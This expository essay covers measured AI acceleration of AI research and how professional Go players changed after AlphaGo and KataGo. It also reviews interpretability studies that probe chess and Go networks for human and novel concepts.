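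Small differences in the second condition compound over generations. Suppose the first generation adds one unit of progress, and each later one adds r times as much as the one before. The total after ten generations is 4.5 units if r is 0.8, 10 if r is 1, and 26 if r is 1.2. Lambert expects progress to look "more linear than exponential", which means r close to 1. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, but a useful model must do many things well. Lambert argues that the hardest part of later training is gaining the last few percentage points without damaging other abilities, and that adding agents increases repetition.

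OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents finished research tasks without human help. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the increase may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate, rather than from better agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

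This unevenness limits the total speed-up. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and the other 20% still took people as long as before, research would go five times faster. Better agents would make no further difference until they took over some of that 20%. In its September report, OpenAI also expects the least automatable tasks and computing power to become the bottlenecks. People at OpenAI still set research priorities and chose which results to pursue.

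The best evidence for a compounding loop comes from Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck for the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes METR's report as a sign that full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away if the trend continues.

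Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, criticises forecasts that rely on benchmarks. By Naam's reading of OpenAI's data, agents reach 80% success only on tasks that take a person about 12 minutes, while extrapolating from benchmarks gives nearly 27 hours. Messy or impossible assignments could explain part of the gap, but research normally includes them.

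The doubling at Anthropic counts against Lambert's forecast of nearly linear progress, but it doesn't refute Lambert's reasoning, because METR measured well-defined tasks, where Lambert expected agents to do best. A single doubling is also compatible with both nearly linear and compounding progress, since new tools can raise the pace of research once without raising it again. If progress were compounding, the pace would keep rising with each generation of models, including on work that has no simple score.

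There are early signs that agents are contributing ideas as well as labour. OpenAI researchers told interviewers that people had come up with the sampled ideas from GPT-6 Astra's development, but that the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI has proposed that all AI laboratories regularly publish indicators of recursive self-improvement, which would at least show whether this trend continues.

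## Why the Go moves were hard to explain, and what players learned from them

AlphaGo Zero generated its games to train a network, but people studied them too, and the program could not tell them why it had chosen a move. Someone who calls such a move hard to understand could mean any of four things:

- It is surprising: strong players did not expect it.
- It is unexplained: the program gives no reason for it.
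- It is uncheckable: people can't tell whether it is good.
- It is unlearnable: people can't use the idea in their own games.

All the program's moves are unexplained, even the ordinary ones, but far fewer are surprising. A surprising move may still be easy for players to check and learn.

### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. The most famous move was move 37 of the second game, when AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's, on the side facing the centre. Players call this a shoulder hit and use it to press a stone down towards the edge of the board. They usually played it on the fourth line from the edge, against a stone on the third. AlphaGo played it on the fifth line, which let Lee build territory along the fourth. By conventional standards, that was too much territory to give up for some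 influence in the centre.

On the English-language broadcast, Michael Redmond, a professional of the top rank, called AlphaGo's move very strange, and the other commentator thought it was a mistake. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply. Fan Hui, the European champion who had lost to AlphaGo five months earlier, found it strange at first and then beautiful. AlphaGo won the game. The Verge's *Google's DeepMind beats Lee Se-dol again to go 2-0 up* (2016) quotes Lee as saying, "Yesterday I was surprised but today it's more than that".

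David Silver, who led the research, later reported that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing Move 37 at 1 in 10,000. It could make that estimate because, unlike AlphaGo Zero, it had a policy network trained on strong players' moves. The low probability meant that a person was unlikely to choose the move, not that the move was bad. Because AlphaGo had learned from human games, Move 37 is a poor example of what a program finds without human data. AlphaGo departed from human habits because of its search and a value network trained on self-play.

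In AlphaGo Zero's formula, which is close to the one AlphaGo used, a move with a prior of 0.0001 and no visits gets an exploration bonus of only 0.1 after a million simulations, if the constant k is 1. After ten visits to the move, the bonus falls below 0.01. Because the bonus was so small, the search had to choose move 37 based on the values of the positions it led to.

Surprise depends on what the observer has learned, and a human move can surprise a program too. In the fourth game, Lee played a move that AlphaGo had also given a 1-in-10,000 chance of being played. The program played badly afterwards, and Lee won his only game of the match.

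These two moves differ in how well people can check them. Lee's move came in the middle of a fight, so professionals could work through the replies, and they eventually found one that would have defeated it. Move 37 didn't start a fight, and its benefits were spread over the board and the next 170 or so moves, which is further ahead than anyone can read. AlphaGo's win is only weak evidence that the move was good, because it was one of more than a hundred that AlphaGo played. Anyone can now analyze the position with a stronger program, but that program learned through a similar training loop and may share some of AlphaGo's errors.

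People can learn from a move they cannot check. Fan Hui practised against AlphaGo in the months before the match. It never explained a move, but *Wired* reported that his world ranking rose from 633rd to somewhere in the 300s.

### The 3-3 invasion and the joseki that came and went

Many games begin with a stone on a 4-4 point, which is on the fourth line from both edges of a corner. The opponent can take the corner by playing under that stone, on the 3-3 point. Professionals had always known this invasion but thought it was bad early in the game, because the invader gets only a small territory, perhaps ten points, while the other player gets a wall of stones facing the open board. So professionals usually waited until other stones nearby had made the wall less useful.

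AlphaGo Master often invaded corners in the opening during its 60 online wins against professionals. People studied the games and worked out why this could be good. In the old sequence, the invader finished with two moves along the second line that forced the opponent to repair the wall. Master left out those two moves, so the wall kept its weak points and Master could play elsewhere sooner. A player can remember this explanation, apply it to another corner and argue about exceptions. The early invasion soon became a standard opening move.

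AlphaGo Zero also found the 3-3 invasion, without seeing any human games. Silver and colleagues tracked which corner sequences it played during training. After 10 hours, the sequence it played most often included a weak move. After 47 hours, it most often played a version of the 3-3 invasion that professionals also play, but it later preferred a new variation. It rediscovered five common human joseki and eventually favoured variations that nobody had known.

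The program arrived at human joseki without a human teacher, which is good evidence that they were sensible. Its later move away from them is weaker evidence that they were wrong, because both sides in self-play are the same program. A slightly better reply can drive a sequence out of use even if the old version loses only a fraction of a point.

The developers didn't explain why AlphaGo Zero learned ladders so late, but a plausible reason is that ladders were harder for it than for people. A person only needs to understand that the chase repeats the same few moves diagonally across the board until it reaches the edge or another stone. AlphaGo Zero's search had to follow the chase move by move, sometimes for dozens of moves, and its network had to learn from examples which distant stones would change the outcome. KataGo avoids much of this work because its input includes information about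 ladders.

### Moves that seemed slack

When AlphaGo was ahead, it often made moves that gave points away. In May 2017, it won the first game of its match against Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by half a point. That is the smallest possible margin, so the game looked close.

The training target explains these moves. A win by half a point and a win by 40 points both count as +1, so training doesn't favour the larger win. Suppose one move leads to an average win of 12 points but loses 5% of the time, and another leads to an average win of 2 points but loses 2% of the time. AlphaGo picks the second. This looks like a ten-point mistake to a spectator who thinks in points, but anyone who knows that the program maximises its chance of winning can understand the choice without looking inside the network.

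Slack moves are also easier to check than Move 37. Near the end of a game, most of the territory is settled, so a professional can count the score and confirm that the lead is still safe.

Frank Lantz, a game designer, had seen a deep lesson in these moves, that people had been wrong to chase large margins when only the win matters. The Go teacher Nate Morse, whom Lantz interviewed in 2026, was less impressed. Morse would gladly use a program's winning percentage during a game, but a human player can't calculate one at the board, and counting points is the best substitute. KataGo also considers points when choosing moves, so it gives fewer away.

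### What players get in place of a reason

A modern Go program marks the moves it is considering and shows each one's winning percentage and how often the search tried it. The user can also step through the expected replies. All of this covers only the current position, and none of it gives the user a reason that applies to other positions too, like the one people found for the 3-3 invasion.

If every variation in the program's search tree ends with a captured group, the user can check each line and needs no further explanation. More often, the variations end in quiet positions with nothing captured, and the program just rates one higher than another.

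Morse thinks Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, read variations better than KataGo when they played in 2026. But Shin Jinseo might read out two good lines, one leading to a win by about 7 points and the other to a win by about 9, and be unable to tell which was which. Morse thinks KataGo's advantage is in judging positions like these. Its network combines hundreds of internal signals, most of which have no obvious meaning to a person. If Morse is right, showing people a bigger tree of variations won't help much, because they can't follow KataGo's evaluation of the position at the end of each branch.

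The differences between moves are often tiny. A player who makes five moves that each lose 0.2 points has lost a whole point without making a noticeable mistake. There may be no short explanation for why one of those moves was worse than another move.

Even a careful human check can go wrong. Morse studied a game that KataGo played against itself and thought the program had overlooked a clever tactical move about 50 moves ahead. Its records showed that it had found the move and allowed it anyway, as part of the most complicated way to avoid losing by a point. In other cases, the program is wrong. Shin Jinseo, commenting on his own championship games, has rejected some of KataGo's recommendations as errors, and the cyclic attacks exposed much larger ones.

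### Why an estimate in points helped

Earlier programs gave players only a winning percentage. KataGo also estimates the final margin in points, and Morse says this made it more useful for teaching than any program before it.

A percentage is a poor measure of how bad a mistake was. Suppose the final margin follows a bell curve around the current lead, and the curve gets narrower as the game goes on. The same three-point mistake then has very different effects:

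| Situation | Standard deviation of the final margin | Chance of winning before | Chance of winning after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening, even game | 15 points | 50% | 42% |
| Endgame, even game | 3 points | 50% | 16% |
| Endgame, 15 points ahead | 3 points | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

A player who reviewed this game by win percentage would worry about the second mistake, pay some attention to the first and miss the third, even though all three lost the same number of points.

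Players also count points themselves, so they can compare their count with KataGo's. If a player's count puts Black ahead by 2 and KataGo's puts White ahead by 4, the counts differ by six points. KataGo's predictions of who will own each part of the board can help the player find where the difference comes from.

Morse uses the estimate to test ideas. He might guess that a different move would gain half a point, try it and find that it loses three. He then has to work out why and try again. The program still gives no reasons, but its estimates help him quickly rule out bad explanations, and he no longer needs to find a stronger player to ask.

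### Did professionals improve, or just memorise?

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues measured how professional Go play changed. They analyzed 5.8 million moves from games played between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. KataGo ran 10,000 simulations for each decision, and the researchers compared the win rate of the human's move with that of KataGo's best move. The smaller the difference, the higher the quality score.

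The quality of players' moves hardly changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top professionals and strong programs became available. After AlphaGo, players also tended to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game, as measured by the first move that created a sequence new to the researchers' records.

The new moves also got better. Before AlphaGo, they scored 0.61 points lower than other moves on the quality index, with adjustments for the player and the stage of the game. After AlphaGo, other moves improved by 0.60 points and new ones by 1.11, which nearly closed the gap.

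Players could have achieved some of this improvement by memorising the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues looked at situations where memory should be less useful. The human moves that differed from KataGo's first choice, about 60% of the total, also improved, as did replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's best line. The quality of moves 21 to 50 also rose, although 99% of games have diverged from every earlier game by move 21.

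These tests rule out the simplest kind of copying, in which a player plays a whole opening from memory. They are less convincing against memorised pieces of openings. The full board position can be new even when the player knows the pattern in every corner, and a player may not reach the last corner until move 40. A player could also have memorised a move that isn't KataGo's first choice, since it could be KataGo's second choice or the first choice of another program the player studied. And because KataGo graded the moves, players who trained with it would score well partly because they favour the same moves, though KataGo is strong enough that most of the moves it favours are probably good.

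The online discussion *how go players disempower themselves to ai* includes the more pessimistic claim that players have improved only in their play before move 60. Shin and colleagues can't settle this because they didn't examine later moves. If the claim is right, professionals have learned much better openings from AI, but not the judgment that makes the programs so strong in the rest of the game.

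### Better corners, fewer kinds of them

*The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compares how often professional Go players used different corner patterns before and after February 2017, when the public could first download a strong AI program. The study covers nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021 and defines a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in a corner.

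The previously popular joseki quickly disappeared. The pattern that became the most popular went from a share of about 0% to 18.7%. By the programs' estimates, the new patterns were also fairer to both players, as joseki are supposed to be.

Variety fell at the same time. For about 15 years, the four most common patterns had made up 8% to 13% of the total, but their share then jumped to as much as 37%. The sum of the squares of all the patterns' shares, a standard measure of concentration, rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, which is like going from 200 equally popular patterns to 20.

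This is compatible with the finding that play became more novel, because that study compared each game with past games, while this one compared players with one another. If everyone drops the old patterns for the same few new ones, play can be both more novel and less varied. The same corner sequences can also appear in many combinations. Morse says the programs' main lesson about joseki was that a player can break off almost any sequence early if the position on the rest of the board justifies it.

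The strongest players changed their play most. By 2021, the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of those used by the top tenth of professionals, compared with 52.6% for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues argue that because the AI's moves come without explanations, only players with enough skill can work out what they mean and how to continue.

That may well be true, but the same figures would appear if top players spent more time memorising. They have more to gain from preparation, and their opponents are more likely to punish an outdated pattern. The study also found that players now spend less time on these opening patterns and more on later moves, as one would expect if they had learned the patterns at home. None of this measures understanding, which researchers would have to test by giving players unfamiliar positions where the usual pattern is wrong and seeing who notices.

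### The answer key

MIT Technology Review revisited AI's effect on Go in February 2026, ten years after Lee Sedol's match. According to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, professionals now train with KataGo every day and reproduce its moves instead of developing their own style. Lee, who retired in 2019, told the magazine that he had learned Go as an art, and that copying moves from an answer key is no longer art.

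Shin Jinseo's moves match KataGo's first choice 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5% for professionals, according to a Korean league study cited in Live in the Future's *The World's Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI*. Strong players can agree with a strong program without copying it, because both find the same good moves. Minkyu Shin and colleagues studied 71 years of games, most of them played before AlphaGo, and found that about 40% of the moves matched KataGo's choice. That figure covers only the first 60 moves of each game, so it isn't directly comparable with Shin Jinseo's, but it does show that a match rate in the thirties needn't come from imitation.

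Copying also has a practical weakness, because KataGo's ratings are based on both sides continuing about as well as KataGo would. A move may be half a point better only for someone who can find the next ten moves, and a player who can't might be better off with a simpler one.

How people study probably matters more than how often they agree with the program. Morse says weaker players now tend to believe every position has a right answer, and they state it too confidently because KataGo agrees. If they look at its move before thinking of their own, they have no question to ask. A commenter in the discussion of how players disempower themselves recommends playing a whole game without help and then comparing one's moves with the program's. The commenter calls this "on-policy distillation", a term for training a student model on a teacher's corrections to the student's own output.

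Explicit reasons may matter less than they seem to. A reader commenting on an essay by Karlsson suggests that seeing many variations and refutations could train a player's pattern recognition directly, much as games train a network. Such a player would choose better moves but still be unable to say why. Human experts were often in that position before AI, and if we say they understood the game, it would be odd to say that players who learn from AI are only copying.

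AI has also let people check experts' play. One player who used it to analyse leading male professionals' games no longer sees those players as infallible, according to an excerpt from an MIT Technology Review article that smatovic (2026) quotes in the forum thread *Article*.

### Shin Jinseo against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jinseo played three games against KataGo in Seoul with a two-stone handicap, so he had two black stones on the board before KataGo's first move. Morse values this handicap at about 18.5 points. Shin lost the first game. He won the second by 4.5 points after 290 moves, as 천 (2026) reported in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*. He won the third by 11.5 points.

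Shin Jinseo had other advantages besides the handicap. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) mentions a time advantage intended to make the match roughly even. Live in the Future gives the limits as five hours for Shin and 20 seconds a move for KataGo. KataGo also wasn't allowed to calculate during his turns, and the organisers had toned down the features that make it play more aggressively in handicap games.

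For those games, KataGo has a mode that it learned by playing against copies of itself that searched less. In this mode, it plays moves that a weaker opponent will probably fail to answer correctly, even if a perfect opponent would refute them. Without it, KataGo plays as if its opponent were equally strong, which makes it harder to catch up from 18 points behind.

Still, the result was impressive. FineArt, another top program, wins around 90% of its casual online games against professionals who have the same handicap. Even if Shin Jinseo had a 15% chance in each game, he would win at least two out of three only about 6% of the time. Either he played exceptionally well, the conditions helped him a lot, or both, and we can't tell from three games how much each contributed.

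In the first game, KataGo opened with a very unusual approach to a corner. Shin Jinseo took it as a sign that the program was trying to exploit him instead of playing its best moves. This made him too defensive, and he then overcompensated by starting a fight in the centre, and lost. Morse also thought at first that the handicap mode was on, and still finds the move astonishingly unlikely without it. Both of them had to guess at the reason for the move because the program didn't give one.

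In the second game, the players entered one of the longest and most complicated joseki, which filled a whole corner. Shin Jinseo played it perfectly because he had already memorised KataGo's answers. That left less of the board for KataGo to complicate, and he later survived a large fight.

In the third game, Shin Jinseo deliberately gave up small parts of his lead to keep the position simple. He lost only about 7 points over the whole game, and Morse saw nothing he would call a mistake. This kind of play had baffled spectators when AlphaGo did it. Shin had no winning percentage to consult, so he had to judge for himself how many points he could safely give up.

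Taken literally, a loss of 7 points would mean that Shin Jinseo could nearly draw with KataGo if he moved first, with no extra stones. Morse calls that absurd, and Shin doesn't believe it either. In an interview with 김 (2026), *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신”*, Shin said that he did not consider the result a win over AI and that an even game was still too hard, but that he had gained confidence that people could narrow the gap.

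Live in the Future quotes him as saying that simply copying AI moves had led to heavy fighting and easy losses, and that he had learned to build positions in his own style. But he won the second game partly with moves he had copied from KataGo, which worked because he also knew when a corner full of settled stones would suit him.

The sponsors hope to hold a match every year and gradually strengthen KataGo's settings. Morse expects that next time KataGo may have its handicap mode on and be able to calculate during its opponent's turns, with the handicap still at two stones.

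## Finding human and new concepts inside self-taught networks

A player who studies with KataGo sees only its moves and estimates. Researchers can also examine the network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. These numbers aren't labeled, so to find out whether a chess network distinguishes safe kings from exposed ones, for example, researchers have to work out which of thousands of numbers change when a king is in danger.

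### Reading a concept with a probe

A probe is a simple model that tries to read a named concept from a network's activations. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes on a network that had learned chess entirely from self-play. One of their concepts was the bishop pair, which is 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. For each layer, they trained a probe of the form

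g(z) = σ(w·z + b)

Here z is the list of the layer's 16,384 activations, w is the list of weights the probe learns, b is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability. The network doesn't change while the probe is trained. The training penalises large weights, so the probe has to rely on only a few activations. The researchers then test the probe on new positions.

A high probe score doesn't by itself show that the network has learned a concept. The network's input already marks the squares that hold bishops, so a probe that gave each mark a weight of 10 and set b to −15 would output 99.3% for a player with two bishops and 0.7% for a player with one, without using anything the network had learned. McGrath and colleagues therefore compared each layer with the raw input and with an untrained network. If a probe does better on the trained network's deeper layers than on either of these,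 training has made the concept easier to read. This is another example of usable information, because the answer was always on the board but a simple formula couldn't extract it.

Even when a probe for a concept scores well, the network may not use that concept to choose moves, because the probe may have found something else that usually goes with it. For example, a network might track only how many open lines lead to the king. A probe for king safety would score well on ordinary positions, but the network would miss an attack by knights.

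The obvious test is to change the concept and see whether the move changes. McGrath and colleagues explain why this is difficult in the longer 2021 version of their paper. If a queen is shielding its king, moving the queen out of the line of attack to safety also exposes the king to check, so several concepts change at once. Editing the network's activations directly avoids that problem, but it may put the network into a state that no real position produces.

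Low scores are ambiguous too. A network may spread a concept over many activations, and a probe that can use only a few of them will miss it.

### Material first, king safety later

McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero for the parts of the evaluation formula in Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and for 116 concepts of their own. They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and repeated this for every layer at many points during a million steps of AlphaZero's training.

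Many concepts were hard to read from AlphaZero's network until about 32,000 training steps, when the probes' accuracy began to rise quickly. From 64,000 steps on, a probe on the tenth of the 20 main layers explained more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score, although AlphaZero's training included no Stockfish scores or human games.

The researchers also did the reverse, predicting AlphaZero's value estimate from human concepts. When they used only piece counts, the fitted worth of a knight, bishop, rook or queen settled close to the values beginners learn. When they used broader concepts, material and space mattered first, at about 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility gained substantial weight only at around 32,000.

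Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, had not yet seen the other results when he reached a similar conclusion by studying games between versions of AlphaZero. The 32,000-step version won all 100 games against the 16,000-step version, which misjudged exchanges of pieces. The 64,000-step version then beat the 32,000-step one 79 times, with 20 draws and one loss, mainly because it better detected when a king was in danger.

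In the 12 positions where a probe most overrated White compared with Stockfish, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to account for such a capture because its search always continues to the end of an exchange. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through one, so its network apparently learned to account for the next move.

Probes worked less well in the later layers. Scores for threats and material imbalance peaked early in the network and then fell, either because later layers no longer used the information or because they stored it in a more complicated form. An automatic method found patterns in the later layers, but most had no known meaning.

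Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar decline in a grandmaster-level chess transformer with 270 million weights. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones. They call the deeper representations "alien". That may be too strong, because a concept may still be present even if a simple method can't detect it.

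Some of a network's preferences are also accidents of training. In the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening, many experts consider two replies on Black's third move equally good. When McGrath's group trained AlphaZero four times, two of the networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and two gave the alternative more than 85%. Someone looking for a chess reason behind one network's choice could easily find one that doesn't hold for another network.

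### Go terms in 10,000 annotated games

Chess programs supply ready-made formulas for many concepts, but nobody has a good formula for Go ideas such as influence. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, used people's written comments instead. They collected 10,000 games from the Go Teaching Ladder, where volunteers reviewed the games of weaker players, and kept the 9,524 on full-size boards, which had about 458,000 comments. They then trained a probe to predict from the network's activations whether the comment on a position contained a particular term.

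They tested two networks, one that had learned to imitate human moves and ELF OpenGo, which learned from self-play. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a position whose comment contains the term higher than one whose comment doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Term | Rough meaning | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
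| Joseki | Established corner sequence | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Ko | Repeating capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Eye | Enclosed empty space | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Cut | Move that separates two groups | 0.64 | 0.65 |

The two networks' scores were very similar across all the words, so a network doesn't need human games to develop features that match human vocabulary. Some low scores come from the comments, since reviewers rarely point out an obvious eye. When Tomlin and colleagues used simple rules to detect eyes, cuts, ladders and walls on the board, ELF OpenGo's average score was 0.98, compared with 0.70 for the words. The rule-based patterns were easiest to read in early layers, and the words in later ones.

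The word "opponents" scored 0.89, higher than most Go terms, although it isn't a Go concept. Reviewers presumably use it more often in situations that the probe can detect.

Such a test can miss the difference between a network's shortcut and the human concept of an "eye". The cyclic attack also works on ELF OpenGo, probably because the network's method of evaluating eyes and liberties fails on loops of stones. Loops are so rare in ordinary games that a probe tested on those games would almost certainly not reveal the difference.

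### Looking for concepts that people don't have

Probes can find only the concepts that someone thought to look for. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues instead looked for chess ideas in AlphaZero that people didn't already know. They published the final version in PNAS as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

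They began with positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves, because the stronger version had probably learned something about these positions late in training. For each one, they ran AlphaZero's search and compared the line of play it chose with a line it had considered and rejected. They then looked for a list of weights, v, that solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step

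Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activations at the same step of the chosen and rejected lines, and ‖v‖₁ is the total size of the weights. Keeping this total small favours a vector that uses few activations.

Suppose there are only three activations and two steps. The table shows how much higher each activation is in the chosen line:

| Activation | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | −1 |
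| B | +1 | +1 |
| C | 0 | +2 |

Suppose the chosen line has to score at least 1 point higher at both steps. Without a margin, a vector of zeros would satisfy the condition. A weight of 1 on B is enough. A and C together would also work, but they would need a total weight of 1.25, so the method picks B. The real network has thousands of activations. The researchers also used rejected lines that split off at later steps, which makes it harder for a meaningless vector to fit by chance.

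A vector that separates lines in one position may not apply to any other, so Schut and colleagues looked for more positions where it separated the chosen line from a rejected one. They used these positions as puzzles for two tests.

The researchers first checked whether a weaker network could learn the concept. As the student, they used the latest version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the concept's puzzles. It could therefore play chess but seemed not to have learned the concept. They trained it on some of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Other students, trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, improved less, so the benefit didn't come only from imitating a stronger player.

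This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers link that figure to the 20% rule for choosing the student, so many candidates may have failed for lack of a suitable student rather than because the idea was impossible to teach.

The second test was for novelty. The researchers fed AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network and, for each set of games, extracted the main directions in which the activations varied. They tried to rebuild each concept vector from a limited number of directions from each set. They kept the vector only if the directions from AlphaZero's games gave the better fit for every number they tried. This removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

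This filter is reasonable, but it measures what people know only indirectly. It is based on what grandmasters played, so it could count an idea as new if they knew about it but thought it was bad.

### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tested the surviving concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles in total, but the scores come from only the 12 to 16 in the first stage and a similar number in the last.

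| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The 2023 version gives the last score as 44%, which is 7 out of 16.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakened the position of Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for two lesser pieces and have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

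Players have long known about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the way AlphaZero combined the two ideas seems to be new. Even the researchers couldn't say exactly what the puzzles for this concept had in common, so the grandmaster may have learned an idea that nobody can put into words.

The evidence that the players learned these concepts is fairly weak. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and the paper gives a standard error of 0.12. But with that mix of rises and falls, the standard error across the concepts must be at least 0.3. The average gain is probably still above zero, but much less certain than the paper suggests.

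The study also had no comparison group, so it can't rule out that the players learned something more general, that the answers to these puzzles tend to be quiet, strange-looking moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think players at this level are less likely to be affected. They could have tested it by having other grandmasters study AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions, a control they did use for the student networks.

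The test also counted a move as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. AlphaZero is much stronger than any human, so its move is usually good, but another move might have been equally good. Since nobody measured the players' results in later games, we don't know whether the lesson made them stronger.

The filters also favoured ideas that were easy to learn. The students were networks like AlphaZero, and the human learners were among the best players ever. The experiment suggests that people can learn some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas, but it doesn't show what share they could learn.

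### Breaking a Go position into groups of stones

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game and Let People Learn*, tried to break KataGo's value estimate into the effects of particular groups of stones. They removed stones from the board in every combination and recorded how White's advantage changed. For two stones, the interaction is

v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

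Suppose the advantage is 0 with neither stone, 0.2 with only the first, 0.3 with only the second and 1.5 with both. The interaction is 1.0, the part of the advantage that exists only when both stones are present. The same calculation works for larger groups, but each extra stone doubles the number of combinations. Zhou and colleagues therefore chose ten stones in each position and kept the rest fixed.

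More than 90% of the interactions were small, but the researchers still needed about 100 to 250 interactions to reproduce KataGo's estimates for a single position. To simplify this, they looked for smaller combinations of stones that appeared in many interactions and showed some of these combinations to professional players.

Some of the contributions attributed to groups of stones made sense to the professionals. In one position, adding a white stone to a group lowered the group's contribution to White's advantage, and they agreed that the stone was a wasted move. Other contributions confused them. One group of four stones helped White by 1.34, but replacing one of those stones with another made a group that helped Black by 1.71.

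The confusing groups might contain new knowledge about Go, or they might come from the method. Removing stones creates positions that would never occur in a game, and self-play programs can be badly wrong about positions missing from their training. Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether studying the groups improved anyone's play.

### Planning inside Leela Chess Zero

DeepMind hasn't released AlphaZero's network, so other researchers often study Leela Chess Zero, an open program built on the same design. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) adapts Schut's comparison of good and bad lines. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of features without labels and rewrites activations as combinations of a few of them. Poupart trained one on pairs of lines and separated the features the lines shared from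 those that differed.

One feature seemed to respond to the safety of pieces and another to threats by rooks, but Poupart hand-picked these examples. A probe that used all the features to pick out positions from the better lines was right about 58% of the time, not far above guessing, so the features captured only a little of what makes one plan better than another.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) found stronger evidence that Leela's network looks ahead without help from the search. They used activation patching, which, unlike a probe, tests cause and effect. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version with a different solution. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original run and measured how much the network's choice of move changed.

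In some positions, the squares that pieces would reach later in the solution had an unusually large effect, so the network was using information about future moves to choose the current one. A probe could predict the player's move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where Leela identified a single best line. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends this work and reports signs of look-ahead up to seven moves deep, though the amount varies greatly between positions.

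Leela can also find the correct move and then choose a different one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes a way to see which move the network would choose if it stopped at a given layer. Play generally gets stronger from layer to layer, but in some puzzles, which the paper calls "forgotten", a middle layer favors the correct move and the final layer doesn't. The look-ahead still works normally in these puzzles, but a learned preference for safety overrides it. When the researchers adjusted the activations to weaken that preference, the network solved most of the forgotten puzzles.

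Preferring safe moves is sensible in most positions, because giving up a piece is usually a mistake. In these puzzles, though, the network's training target would have put nearly all its weight on the correct move. Someone who had found the look-ahead inside Leela and assumed that it determined the move would have wrongly predicted Leela's moves in these positions.

### How much of the play this explains

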